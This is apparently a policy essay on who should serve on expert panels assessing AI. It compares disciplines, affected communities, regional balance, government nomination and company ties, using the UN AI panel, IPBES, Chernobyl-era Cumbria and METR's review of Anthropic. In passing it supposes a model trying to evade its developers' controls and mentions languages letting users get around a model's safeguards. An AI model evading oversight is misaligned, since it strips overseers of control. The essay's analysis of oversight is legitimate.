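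The narrower prediction has been more accurate. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes an AI model that by 2017 could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, but most such models look for one condition in one type of image. General-purpose models can attempt many kinds of image. In 2026, researchers at Ashoka University in India gave 200 varied cases to 16 AI models and a panel of radiologists, and penalised confident errors in the scoring. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best models were nearly level with the radiologists, and newer models may have closed the gap.

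Anyone who acted on Hinton's advice in 2016 would have made the present shortage of radiologists worse, because they take years to train. A doctor writing in The New Republic knew a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Radiologists may still lose work. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this.

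Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists shows how an expert can be roughly right about a technology and badly wrong about its effects. It would take a longer record to judge whether AI researchers forecast badly in general. Gans found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it. But when he and his co-authors studied radiologists' work, they identified five tasks that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine.

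### Which chapters AI researchers should lead

Defenders of technical leadership can accept this criticism and reply that panels need AI researchers for some questions but not others. They can add that people from other fields make the opposite mistake by assuming that AI will stay roughly as it is. An economist's estimate of job losses could be far too low if it were based on last year's systems. Every chapter on the effects of AI relies on assumptions about what AI can do, and an AI researcher should check them.

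This reply supports having AI researchers lead the chapters on capabilities, testing and technical safeguards, and review the others. It gives them no special claim to lead a chapter on employment, because a labour economist would know more about how firms respond when a task becomes cheaper.

Some subjects need joint leadership. Whether a model can evade its developers' controls is a technical question, but a company's decision about whether to keep using a model that has tried to evade them depends on competition, law and management. An AI researcher can measure how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack, but a biologist has to judge whether that help would get the attacker past the hardest steps.

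Whoever leads a whole report also decides how much space each risk gets, and how to weigh a well-documented harm against a worse but more speculative one. Knowledge of AI systems helps with this, as does knowledge of courts, labour markets and public services. The Oxford design would let different experts lead different subjects. Generalists would draft the annual report and have a large say in what it emphasised, but the design does not specify which fields they should come from.

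## The case for more social scientists, lawyers and people affected by AI

Many social scientists and human rights organisations think that knowledge of workplaces, courts and public services is expertise about AI risk itself. In their view, most harm depends on how people deploy a system, who has power over whom, and what institutions do when the system fails. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson gave an early statement of this view in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in Science. They called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying a technology together with the people and organisations around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

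Oduro and Kneese (2024) write in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* that whether a system helps or harms depends on its technical design, social practices and norms, the setting, and who designed and operates it. A computer scientist may be an expert only on the technical design. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

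Law can also change how much harm a system does. When a computer wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the damage is much greater if that person has no right to an explanation or an appeal. In its preliminary report, the UN panel names "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm, a passage Salvaggio (2026) quotes with approval in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

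Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, supply a premise for this case, though they do not propose a panel. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. A panel forecasting AI's effect on medicine would then need someone who knows why trials are slow and whether regulators could safely shorten them.

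The premise does not support the assumption that institutions will stay as they are. Kapoor and colleagues criticise those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. The premise could also be wrong. Some heads of AI companies expect a century of progress within a few years, and if they are right, knowledge of how hospitals work today will be a poor guide to the future.

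### Rethinking who is an AI expert

In September 2024, Nelson's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a meeting to advise the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that had just agreed to test leading companies' models. The participants came from universities, think tanks and civil society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and a digital university in Senegal. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records one participant's remark that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and is not a property of the model itself. The group wanted evaluators to test both models and the settings in which people use them.

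The participants wanted anthropologists and linguists to help with this testing. A model may misread nuances in a language that is scarce in its training data, and in some languages such errors could help users get around its safeguards. Testers who work only in English would not find the problem. The participants also suggested reconsidering who counts as an AI "expert", to include people who study surveillance or the extraction of minerals, energy and data. This uses the word much more loosely, since a specialist in mining can assess one of AI's downsides but has no obvious advantage in evaluating a model.

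Some AI safety researchers accept much of this. Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, who both work on AI safety, co-wrote the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). It acknowledges past conflict between people who study AI's technical dangers and people who study its social effects, but finds that the two groups want many of the same outcomes.

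### What civil society groups asked of the UN

When the UN consulted on its panel in February 2025, human rights organisations asked for a very different membership from the one it eventually got. *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and Global Partners Digital, urged the UN not to define AI expertise as only technical. The two organisations wanted specialists in human rights, democracy, labour rights, environmental justice, and how people harmed by AI can hold those responsible to account. They also wanted members from affected communities, including women and non-binary people, racialised groups, LGBTQIA+ people, migrants, workers and people with disabilities. They suggested 50 to 100 members, with funding for those who could not afford to serve unpaid.

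The digital rights organisation Access Now called for evidence "from both natural and social sciences" in its *Submission on Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wanted people in each sector to nominate their peers, and it wanted the panel to include small groups so that a few voices would not dominate. ARTICLE 19 (2025) told governments in April that the communities "most impacted by AI applications" must be able to take part. In a joint letter that month, ARTICLE 19 and six other organisations objected that the March draft gave civil society no structured role and did not explain how the panel would draw on human rights expertise.

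After the June draft removed the appointment committee, Global Partners Digital called the new selection process more "state-centric" and asked governments to restore a broader role for outside groups in choosing members. Fourteen organisations from the Global South also wanted the committee back, according to Freedom Forum's *FF joins Global South organizations to express concerns on UN AI Panel*. They also asked for human rights expertise among the selection criteria, the inclusion of people with disabilities, and openness about scientific disagreements. Rahimi-Midani (2025) complained in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* that governments invited civil society, academics, industry and affected communities only twice during eight months of negotiations, for a couple of hours each time.

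The groups lost on most of these points. Governments did not restore the committee or pay the members, and only one of the 40 people appointed is primarily a social scientist. ECNL and Global Partners Digital did get a co-chair from civil society or academia, as they had asked, and both Ressa and Bengio meet that description.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In the years after the Chernobyl accident, Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian sheep farmers, whom Collins and Evans class as experts by experience. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) and Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026) show that different people had different parts of the necessary knowledge.

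Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Government scientists said at first that the caesium would have no effect. On 13 May, officials found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, 50% above the level at which Britain intervened. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

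The three-week forecast had a clear scientific basis. Lambs excrete about half of the caesium in their bodies every 12 days, so a lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels would fall to about 450 in three weeks if it ate no more. The scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium and the new grass to be clean, but they had learned this from lowland clay soils. In the acid, peaty hill soil, caesium stays mobile, so plant roots took it up and the sheep ate it again. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions initially covered more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep across Britain and Northern Ireland.

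The farmers had not foreseen this. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had foreseen it and warned the government, but that its advisory bodies favoured physicists' ways of thinking. Wynne thought the question of who had known what was extremely complex. If the ecologists remembered correctly, the failed forecast supports including another science, but does not show that a farmer would have forecast better.

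The farmers knew which remedies would work. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Farmers knew there was far too little of it, and one said the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of the grass. They spread different amounts on different plots and fenced sheep in on each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

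Farmers were less reliable about where the caesium came from. Many blamed Sellafield, the nearby nuclear site, and were partly right. Scientists were too certain that the mix of isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, and later conceded that about half of the caesium came from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site.

The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years. The number of restricted farms in England and Wales had already fallen by about 90% by 1990, so 26 years is an imperfect measure of the original mistake, though people often use it as one. In 1997, radiation scientists discussed alternatives with farmers, their unions, conservation bodies and others. These groups rejected many of the alternatives as bad for the landscape, too costly or damaging to the image of upland lamb. Nisbet writes that for the first 20 years, such discussions overwhelmingly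 favoured keeping the controls. The controls ended after the food regulator, following new international guidance, stopped relying on the level of caesium in the meat and instead estimated the dose to people who ate it. The average dose was less than a tenth of the usual reference level. Consulting those affected had made the policy more acceptable but had not shown that it was no longer necessary.

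Similarly, during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Cumbria, officials searched by helicopter for half a million sheep that did not exist, according to an interviewee in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*. They were estimating the size of flocks in May from June figures from two years earlier, when there were more lambs. The army, by contrast, looked for people who knew the farms.

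These cases may give too favourable an impression of local knowledge. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* describes study after study suggesting that local people understood their conditions better than experts did. But researchers choose such cases because the public has fallen out with the experts. By contrast, *Woolly thinking in the field*, a hostile Times Higher Education review of a book of local case studies modelled on Wynne's, summarised the book as finding that local people had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

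For AI, the nearest equivalent to the farmers may be people who work with these systems every day. A benefits clerk might know that her colleagues accept the computer's recommendation because overruling it means filling in another form. Someone who studied only the software would not learn this. The clerk, however, could not predict from her experience what next year's model will be able to do.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

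A panel can also gain from a mix of fields if its members are no more accurate individually, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose that *n* members each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of a country's jobs that AI will eliminate by 2030. Their errors are equally large on average, and any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the panel's average estimate, as a fraction of one member's variance, is then

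1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*

The formula comes from adding *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between pairs of members, then dividing by *n*². As the panel grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second approaches *r*, so adding members cannot remove the mistakes they share.

| Members | Variance if *r* = 0.3 | Variance if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 19% |
| 40 | 32% | 12% |
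| 100 | 31% | 11% |

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, a group of 40 is about as accurate as three people whose errors are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.1, the group is about as accurate as eight such people. Ten people with a correlation of 0.1 would be more accurate than 100 with a correlation of 0.3.

People who trained in the same field have often read the same papers and learned to trust the same methods, so a panel of machine-learning researchers plausibly has a higher *r* than a mixed one. But the values of 0.3 and 0.1 are only illustrations. A mixed panel may also share more mistakes than its disciplines suggest, for example if all its members rely on the same test results from AI companies.

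The benefit disappears if the new members are much less accurate on the question. Suppose a panel has 40 AI researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, and replacing half of them with people from other fields lowers the correlation between any two members to 0.1. If the newcomers' typical errors are twice as large as the researchers', the variance of the panel's average estimate still falls slightly, from 32% to 28% of a single researcher's. If their errors are three times as large, it rises to 51%. The panel could give more weight to its more accurate members, but it often can't tell who they are.

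Real panels also argue over a text rather than average numbers. A confident minority may persuade everyone else, which would undo some of the benefit of choosing people who think differently. The formula applies only to questions with a right answer, so it cannot show how much space a report should give to discrimination in hiring compared with biological weapons.

### Who would speak for those affected

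Almost everyone is affected by AI in some way, so a panel that reserved seats for affected people would have to decide which groups count. ECNL and Global Partners Digital named six groups, and one person from each group in each of the UN's five regions would fill 30 of the 40 seats. One member could belong to several groups, but a migrant worker from Nepal has no obvious authority to speak for migrants in Brazil, or for other Nepalis.

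The organisations that made these demands are not a cross-section of the public. All seven that signed ARTICLE 19's letter work on digital rights, free expression or civil society law, and none is a trade union or a patients' group. Some organisations also signed more than one of the demands. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, signed that letter, the Global South statement, and a joint submission described in CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*, and Global Partners Digital signed two of the three.

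Supporters of wider membership could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for people with particular knowledge instead of representatives. A blind person who has tested how recruitment software handles screen readers has knowledge a panel can use, and she need not speak for all blind people. This would follow Collins and Evans's distinction between having expertise and having a stake. But it would disappoint some of the groups, which want affected people on the panel partly because they think those people have a right to be there.

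### Whether advocates can assess evidence

Oweke argues that scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible assessments. Appointing campaigners could weaken that credibility. ECNL and Global Partners Digital wanted the UN's separate governance dialogue to identify AI systems to prohibit, including emotion recognition in public spaces and predictive policing. A panel member from either organisation would be judging evidence about technologies that their employer wants banned. The two organisations also wanted the panel to write guidelines for human rights impact assessments, which comes close to setting policy.

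Human rights groups can reply that AI researchers have commitments too, and that a panel should declare and balance its members' commitments because everyone has some. ECNL and Global Partners Digital asked for published declarations of interest and for a panel that set out disagreements without forcing a consensus. Access Now agreed that the panel should make no policy recommendations. These safeguards are reasonable, although declaring an interest does not make anyone impartial.

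The objection that their work is advocacy is weak for most social scientists and lawyers. An economist who measures what happens to wages after firms adopt AI is doing the same kind of work as a computer scientist who measures how well a model writes code. Critics who call the economist's work advocacy and the computer scientist's work science are judging them by subject rather than method.

### Size, and consultation instead of membership

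A larger panel could include more fields and more kinds of experience, but would find it harder to agree on a text. Expanding a panel without changing its mix would also help little. By the arithmetic above, at a correlation of 0.3, going from 40 members to 100 reduces the variance by only about one percentage point. Replacing some members would help more, as long as the newcomers knew the subject.

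Defenders of the panel's current membership can point out that some of its computer scientists study people. One of them, Mennatallah El-Assady, told UN News (2026) that the panel was "not just focusing on AI as a mathematical or algorithmic field" and was also concerned with keeping humans central to decisions. Her research on human-computer interaction helps explain how people use a system, but it is a poor substitute for knowing labour law or how welfare offices work.

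A panel can also consult people without appointing them. The UN panel may already do so informally, and civil society groups review drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Consultation lets authors find the right person for each question, including workers with experience of a particular system, without requiring anyone to give up months of paid work. Access Now wanted the UN panel to go further by holding quarterly consultations across regions and time zones and taking formal comments on interim and final drafts.

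Authors can ignore the people they consult. In Cumbria, the farmers warned the scientists about the fences, and the ecologists say they warned the government about the soil, but neither group had any power over the decision. One-off meetings may not achieve much either. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) concludes from two case studies that sociotechnical research enters policy through lasting relationships, and that translating the findings for officials is not enough. This fits what happened in Cumbria, where farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby institute who lived in the area, talked plainly and admitted what they did not know.

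Requiring authors to publish a reply to every comment, as the IPCC does, would make expert advice harder to ignore. Tucker and colleagues thought the UN panel's first report gave too little attention to the harms of existing systems. They asked for published responses to outside experts, but did not ask for different members. But comments on a draft usually arrive after the authors have settled its subjects and much of its structure. Some social scientists and lawyers would therefore need to be authors from the beginning, when the panel decides what to assess.

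## The case for regional balance and for government nomination

Developing countries also wanted their experts among the authors from the beginning, and many of their governments wanted to help choose those experts. A panel could meet one of these demands without the other, though people often conflate them. The Secretary-General could appoint a Ugandan computer scientist without consulting Uganda's government. Governments could also choose every member of a panel that was still mostly European, if European ministries made most of the nominations.

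There is a fairly strong case for including experts from every region, mainly because of what they know. The case for government nomination rests mainly on trust and is weaker, because governments have accepted a panel they did not choose and withdrawn from one they helped to run.

### What regional experts could add

Global averages can hide what happens in poorer countries. Danish (2026) makes this point in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries. Suppose AI raised output by 3% in the countries that produce 90% of the world's income and cut it by 5% in the rest. World output would still rise by 2.2%, and a report that gave only this figure would omit the losses.

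When the co-chairs of the UN scientific panel briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, delegates described conditions that a global statistic might not show. Bangladesh's delegate was worried about jobs in garments, freelancing and outsourced office work. Morocco's pointed out that only a third of Africans are online. Latvia's asked about languages that AI systems serve badly, a problem that also affects small rich countries. Kenya's added that the risks of AI in health care may differ greatly from those in farming or banking, according to the United Nations transcript.

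An expert who works in a region may know things that a distant colleague would not think to ask about. A labour researcher in Dhaka, for instance, may know whether the official employment figures count people who sew at home for the garment factories. If they do not, a study based on those figures could miss the first jobs lost to AI.

However, the UN panel may only review existing research, and for many countries there is little to review. Indonesia told the co-chairs that AI research from developing countries is still limited, and Morocco said that data were missing for whole countries. Danish wants the panel to determine how much economic value companies extract from developing countries' data. If no sound estimate exists, members from any region can only report that. A regional expert can find local reports that others have missed and point out where a global claim lacks local evidence,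 but the missing studies would still need funding.

Others would choose the best scientists regardless of nationality, because they think evidence means the same thing everywhere. Ressa's account of the drafting gives them some support, since she told governments that members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues. But members who agree on how to read a study may still differ on which studies to look for. Ressa also said members from developing countries had a strong voice in looking for AI's opportunities.

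### Why the Group of 77 wanted governments to nominate

Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN talks, explained their position in June 2026. He argues that governments trust institutions that seem responsive to their priorities and aware of the political circumstances they work in. Too much government involvement can ruin a panel's scientific credibility, but scientists who work in complete isolation may produce findings that policymakers cannot use. His bloc therefore wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. The Global North "fervently opposed" any such link.

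The Group of 77 did not get the link it wanted between governments and the panel. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered when the General Assembly adopted the panel's terms, the group recalled having asked for "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and "a strong intergovernmental framework". It joined the consensus even though the final terms promised governments' nominations only "due consideration".

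A government that has nominated an expert knows at least one person who can explain the findings at home, and it may find it awkward to call the panel foreign or biased. Governments may also know of good scientists whom a reviewer in New York or Geneva would overlook. If governments have no part in choosing the members, the choice falls to UN officials, who have interests of their own.

The Group of 77 supported the 40 members although Guterres had chosen them. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) recognised his efforts to find people from many regions and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The United States, by contrast, has announced that it will leave the biodiversity panel IPBES, where member governments propose experts and approve the summaries. Having a say in choosing the experts therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to accept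 a panel, although two cases cannot show how much it helps.

### What the United States, Ukraine and scientists object to

The United States objected to the UN's authority and to the lack of transparency in the selection. Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact* also quotes her as refusing to cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations record.

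A panel that cannot make rules takes no authority from anyone directly, but governments may use its findings to justify rules. A country that leads in AI has more to lose from such rules than most. Two Americans sit on the panel, but this did not change the US government's position.

Giving governments a larger role would not have addressed Lovelace's worry about authoritarian influence, because authoritarian governments would also nominate candidates. The complaint about transparency is easier to address. IPBES publishes the name and CV of every candidate for its expert body, along with the government that proposed them. The UN could do the same for its AI panel without giving governments more power over who is chosen.

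Ukraine complained about one man, Andrei Neznamov, whom it said Russia had nominated. It cited his post at a state-owned bank and his close links with other Russian institutions. The Associated Press describes him as an expert in AI regulation, ethics and governance, so he may well be qualified. But a government can still pressure an expert if it can end his career.

This is also why many scientists dislike political appointees. A member who owes a seat to a ministry might soften a finding without being told to, and the other members could not easily tell. The problem extends to academics, since some researchers at public universities, as in Algeria, had to get their ministry's approval before they could apply to the UN.

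The panel's procedures limit what one such member can do. Bengio told the General Assembly that no member can veto the majority's view. After drafting, each of the 40 members could approve the preliminary report or have their disagreement stated in it, and all approved. After the European Union asked how the panel would keep members' employers out of its deliberations, Ressa described limits on who may attend meetings or see documents. These rules would not stop a member from telling a government what colleagues had said in private, or from arguing for weaker wording.

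### What China, Iran and India asked for

When the General Assembly appointed the panel, China asked it to make helping countries build AI capacity a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In June, China's delegate warned against an "AI Iron curtain", called for sharing open-source AI, and wanted the report to include practical recommendations. Iran asked that the panel's reports include developing countries' voices and priorities. It also wanted affordable access to technology and AI that respected religious and cultural diversity, national laws and state sovereignty.

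Some of this is a request for evidence that a scientific panel can provide, such as which countries lack computing power and whether open-source models reduce the gap. But the panel makes no recommendations, as Bengio reminded governments, so it cannot urge companies to share their models. It also would not be independent if it let "national laws" limit what it could examine. It might then be unable to report on how a state uses AI to watch or censor its own citizens.

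India agreed with much of what China and Iran said about development, but asked the panel to avoid "policy prescription" and to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks. These developing countries had all endorsed the same Group of 77 statement that morning but disagreed about the panel's purpose, so a Chinese or Indian member could not speak for the Global South as a whole.

### IPBES and its equal regional seats

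IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, has tried both regional quotas and government nomination. Governments founded it in 2012, and more than 150 now belong to it. Its 25-member Multidisciplinary Expert Panel oversees assessments of biodiversity research and selects their authors. According to IPBES's *Note on the nomination and selection process for members* (2025), governments propose candidates for the panel, each of the UN's five regions nominates five, and all the member governments elect the nominees, normally by consensus.

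The table compares the expert panel that served until February 2026 with the UN's AI panel.

| | IPBES expert panel | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 | 40 |
| Main job | Oversees assessments and selects authors | Writes the report |
| Who can propose candidates | Governments | Governments and the candidates themselves |
| Who makes the selection | Regional groups of governments | Secretary-General |
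| Seats per region | 5 | 3 to 15 |
| Women | 8 | 19 |
| Most common background | Natural science (24) | Computer science (32) |

Governments nominated the 25 members of the IPBES panel, but only two members listed a ministry or government department as their employer, one in Pakistan and one in Malaysia. All 25 worked in the region that had nominated them, probably because a government looking for a candidate thinks first of people at its own institutions. By contrast, at least four of the eight Africans on the UN's AI panel work in Europe or North America.

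But giving regions the same number of seats does not ensure that each has as many candidates to choose from. By December 2017, governments had proposed 13 candidates from the Western group for its five seats, but only four from Eastern Europe and three from Asia-Pacific, according to Ecosystem Services Partnership's *Extended deadline to nominate members IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel* (2017). IPBES had to extend the nomination deadline.

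Giving each region the same number of seats would also have done little for developing countries on the AI panel. Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America together would have gone from 22 seats to 24, and Eastern Europe would have gained the most.

#### What evaluators found

In 2025, outside reviewers nominated by IPBES's member governments examined how well it works. *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025) draws on 195 survey responses and on interviews and discussions with more than 110 people. The reviewers called IPBES's inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge a "major success". An IPBES task force helps holders of such knowledge take part as authors and contributors, finds reports outside the academic journals, and brings knowledge holders and authors together in workshops, some of which include visits to communities. In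 the survey, 89% agreed that IPBES recognises and respects this kind of knowledge.

Respondents were less satisfied with the choice of experts, and only about 60% agreed that it was transparent, balanced and inclusive. They thought that developing countries were still often underrepresented, even though these countries hold most of the seats on the body that selects authors. One cause is that governments' national contact points, which find and nominate experts, vary greatly in money and staff. Almost everyone on the expert panel was a natural scientist, only two members had expertise in Indigenous and local knowledge, and no representative of an Indigenous people or local community had ever served on it. Each region chose its own five members under the regional quota, and there was no similar quota for disciplines.

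Studies of particular assessments also have mixed findings. *Knowing And Unknowing Transformative Change* (2026) found that natural science literature dominated an IPBES assessment and that Indigenous knowledge was underrepresented. It attributes this partly to limited diversity among the assessment's authors, but also to IPBES's rules and scientists' ideas of what counts as good evidence. *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence* found that the authors who wrote a different IPBES assessment, on how people value nature, had made a significant effort to review diverse literature. IPBES produced both assessments under the same regional quota, so the quota alone probably does not determine what authors read.

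Governments also approve IPBES's summaries line by line. People told Stott and colleagues that this makes the summaries legitimate, but that the sessions are becoming more adversarial and that delegates now challenge some scientific findings. At the February 2026 session, governments argued over whether a summary about business should mention the consent of Indigenous peoples, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). Much of governments' trust in IPBES may come from approving the summaries rather than from nominating experts. If so, the UN's AI panel could copy the nominations and gain little trust.

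### Whether a seat brings influence

A panel member with little time may not affect the report much. Members of the UN's AI panel are unpaid, and most had two or three meetings a week. IPBES authors also have heavy workloads, and Stott and colleagues found that some get more support from their home institutions than others. When some authors cannot participate fully, the others do more of the work and presumably make more of the decisions.

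The reviewers had similar trouble. Their group was regionally balanced, which made it hard to find meeting times across many time zones. Some members had poor internet connections, and working in English was harder for some than for others. The UN's AI panel also meets mostly online. Travel money would help with in-person meetings, but it would not give a lecturer with a full teaching load more time to write. IPBES limits its own travel support by requiring members from developed countries to find funding elsewhere.

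Members also need to be able to check claims about AI systems. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the "baseline scientific infrastructure" to evaluate advanced systems. Anyone with a subscription can try a publicly available model, but repeating a large safety test takes a lot of computing power and sometimes the company's permission. A panel that reviews research has less need to run such tests than a laboratory does, but members who have run them will find it easier to challenge a colleague's interpretation of the results. Most people with that experience work in rich countries or China.

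Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* takes this argument furthest. Its author once worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where senior officials came from countries with few nuclear scientists at home. The article finds the same pattern in the AI panel, where inclusion works through "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity". Talented people leave to study, build careers abroad and then count towards their home country's representation, while its universities stay as weak as before.

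The article also treats the many small island and African states that missed the vote on the panel as quietly dissatisfied. This is doubtful, because most of them belong to the Group of 77, which spoke in favour of the list, and because small missions to the UN miss many votes.

A panel seat can be useful even when the member's home country has little research capacity, though critics of inclusion without capacity are right about institutions. A Senegalese computer scientist at Princeton can notice that a test of language models covers no West African language, and get the text changed. Her seat does much less to help Senegal use the report or to train the next person who might sit on such a panel, and research funding probably does more for both. Three of the UN panel's 40 members had been partners in a programme of AI research for development run by Canada and Britain, according to IDRC's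 *AI for Development research partners appointed to UN's new expert panel*. This is encouraging, though the programme depends on two rich governments and could end if their priorities change.

### Whether an expatriate represents a region

Members of these panels do not formally represent regions. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and IPBES states that its experts "are not intended to represent any particular region". A professor in Nairobi has no more authority to speak for Kenyans than a Kenyan professor in Toronto.

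If representing a region means knowing it well, whether an expatriate can do it depends on the person and the subject. An expatriate may speak the language, follow the news and work with colleagues at home. Ressa told governments that many members are "hybrid" people who live in one country but move between several. Bissyandé, for example, works in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But someone who left their country 20 years ago may know less about how its hospitals or banks use AI now than a foreigner who has spent ten years studying them.

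Some European members also work abroad. Desmarais counts 12 European members by nationality in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, but Korolova of Latvia and Savarese of Italy work at American universities. Europe still has ten others, while a small region may have only one or two members who know it at all.

Nationality is a weak measure of regional knowledge, and place of work is a better but imperfect one. A panel that wants to know how AI affects West African farms should look for people who have studied those farms and, if candidates are otherwise equal, prefer someone based in West Africa. Choosing that person would also strengthen an institution in the region.

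### How to tell whether regional members change the findings

Ressa said that members gave significant attention to languages in the preliminary report, with examples of languages that AI serves poorly. This attention may have come from members whose countries speak those languages, or equally from the panel's specialists in language technology, some of whom are European or American. The published text does not show who proposed what.

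If the panel published its drafts with the origin of each change, researchers could count how often a regional member added a study, narrowed a global claim or altered a stated level of confidence. They could also compare where the cited research was done, as the study of the IPBES values assessment did, in chapters with and without authors from the region concerned. The comparison would have to account for each chapter's subject, since a chapter on farming in Africa would cite African research whoever wrote it.

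An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give the same studies to several small teams, assign experts from the affected region to half of the teams at random, and have readers compare the conclusions without knowing who wrote them. To measure acceptance separately, they could show officials the same finding under different author lists. If officials trusted the finding more when the list included someone from their region, but the teams had reached the same conclusions, then regional members would affect how governments receive a report but not its conclusions.

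## Should people with ties to AI companies sit on the panels?

A panel member's employer may affect what she can say more than her nationality does. Seven of the UN scientific panel's 40 members have company posts, whereas the International AI Safety Report allows company staff only to comment on drafts. Supporters of including company staff argue that companies hold much of the important evidence and employ many of the people who understand it. Opponents doubt that employees can judge the firms that pay them or speak freely about them.

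Experts can also have ties to AI companies through shares, consulting, research grants or donations. A panel with no company employees may still get much of its evidence from companies.

### What companies know that outsiders do not

Governments want to know how much AI is speeding up AI development, because a large speed-up would leave them less time to prepare for better systems. Most of the evidence is in companies' internal records. Anthropic let outside evaluators see some of it for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and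 employees' use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. The index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models.

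Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

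Anthropic's public statements had also been less informative than its private ones. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below double and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

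A panel that reviewed only published research in August would have seen only the public version. An Anthropic employee on the panel might have known that this version was too definite, but she would have had a duty not to explain why. She could have argued for a higher figure, but her colleagues would have had to trust her or ignore her.

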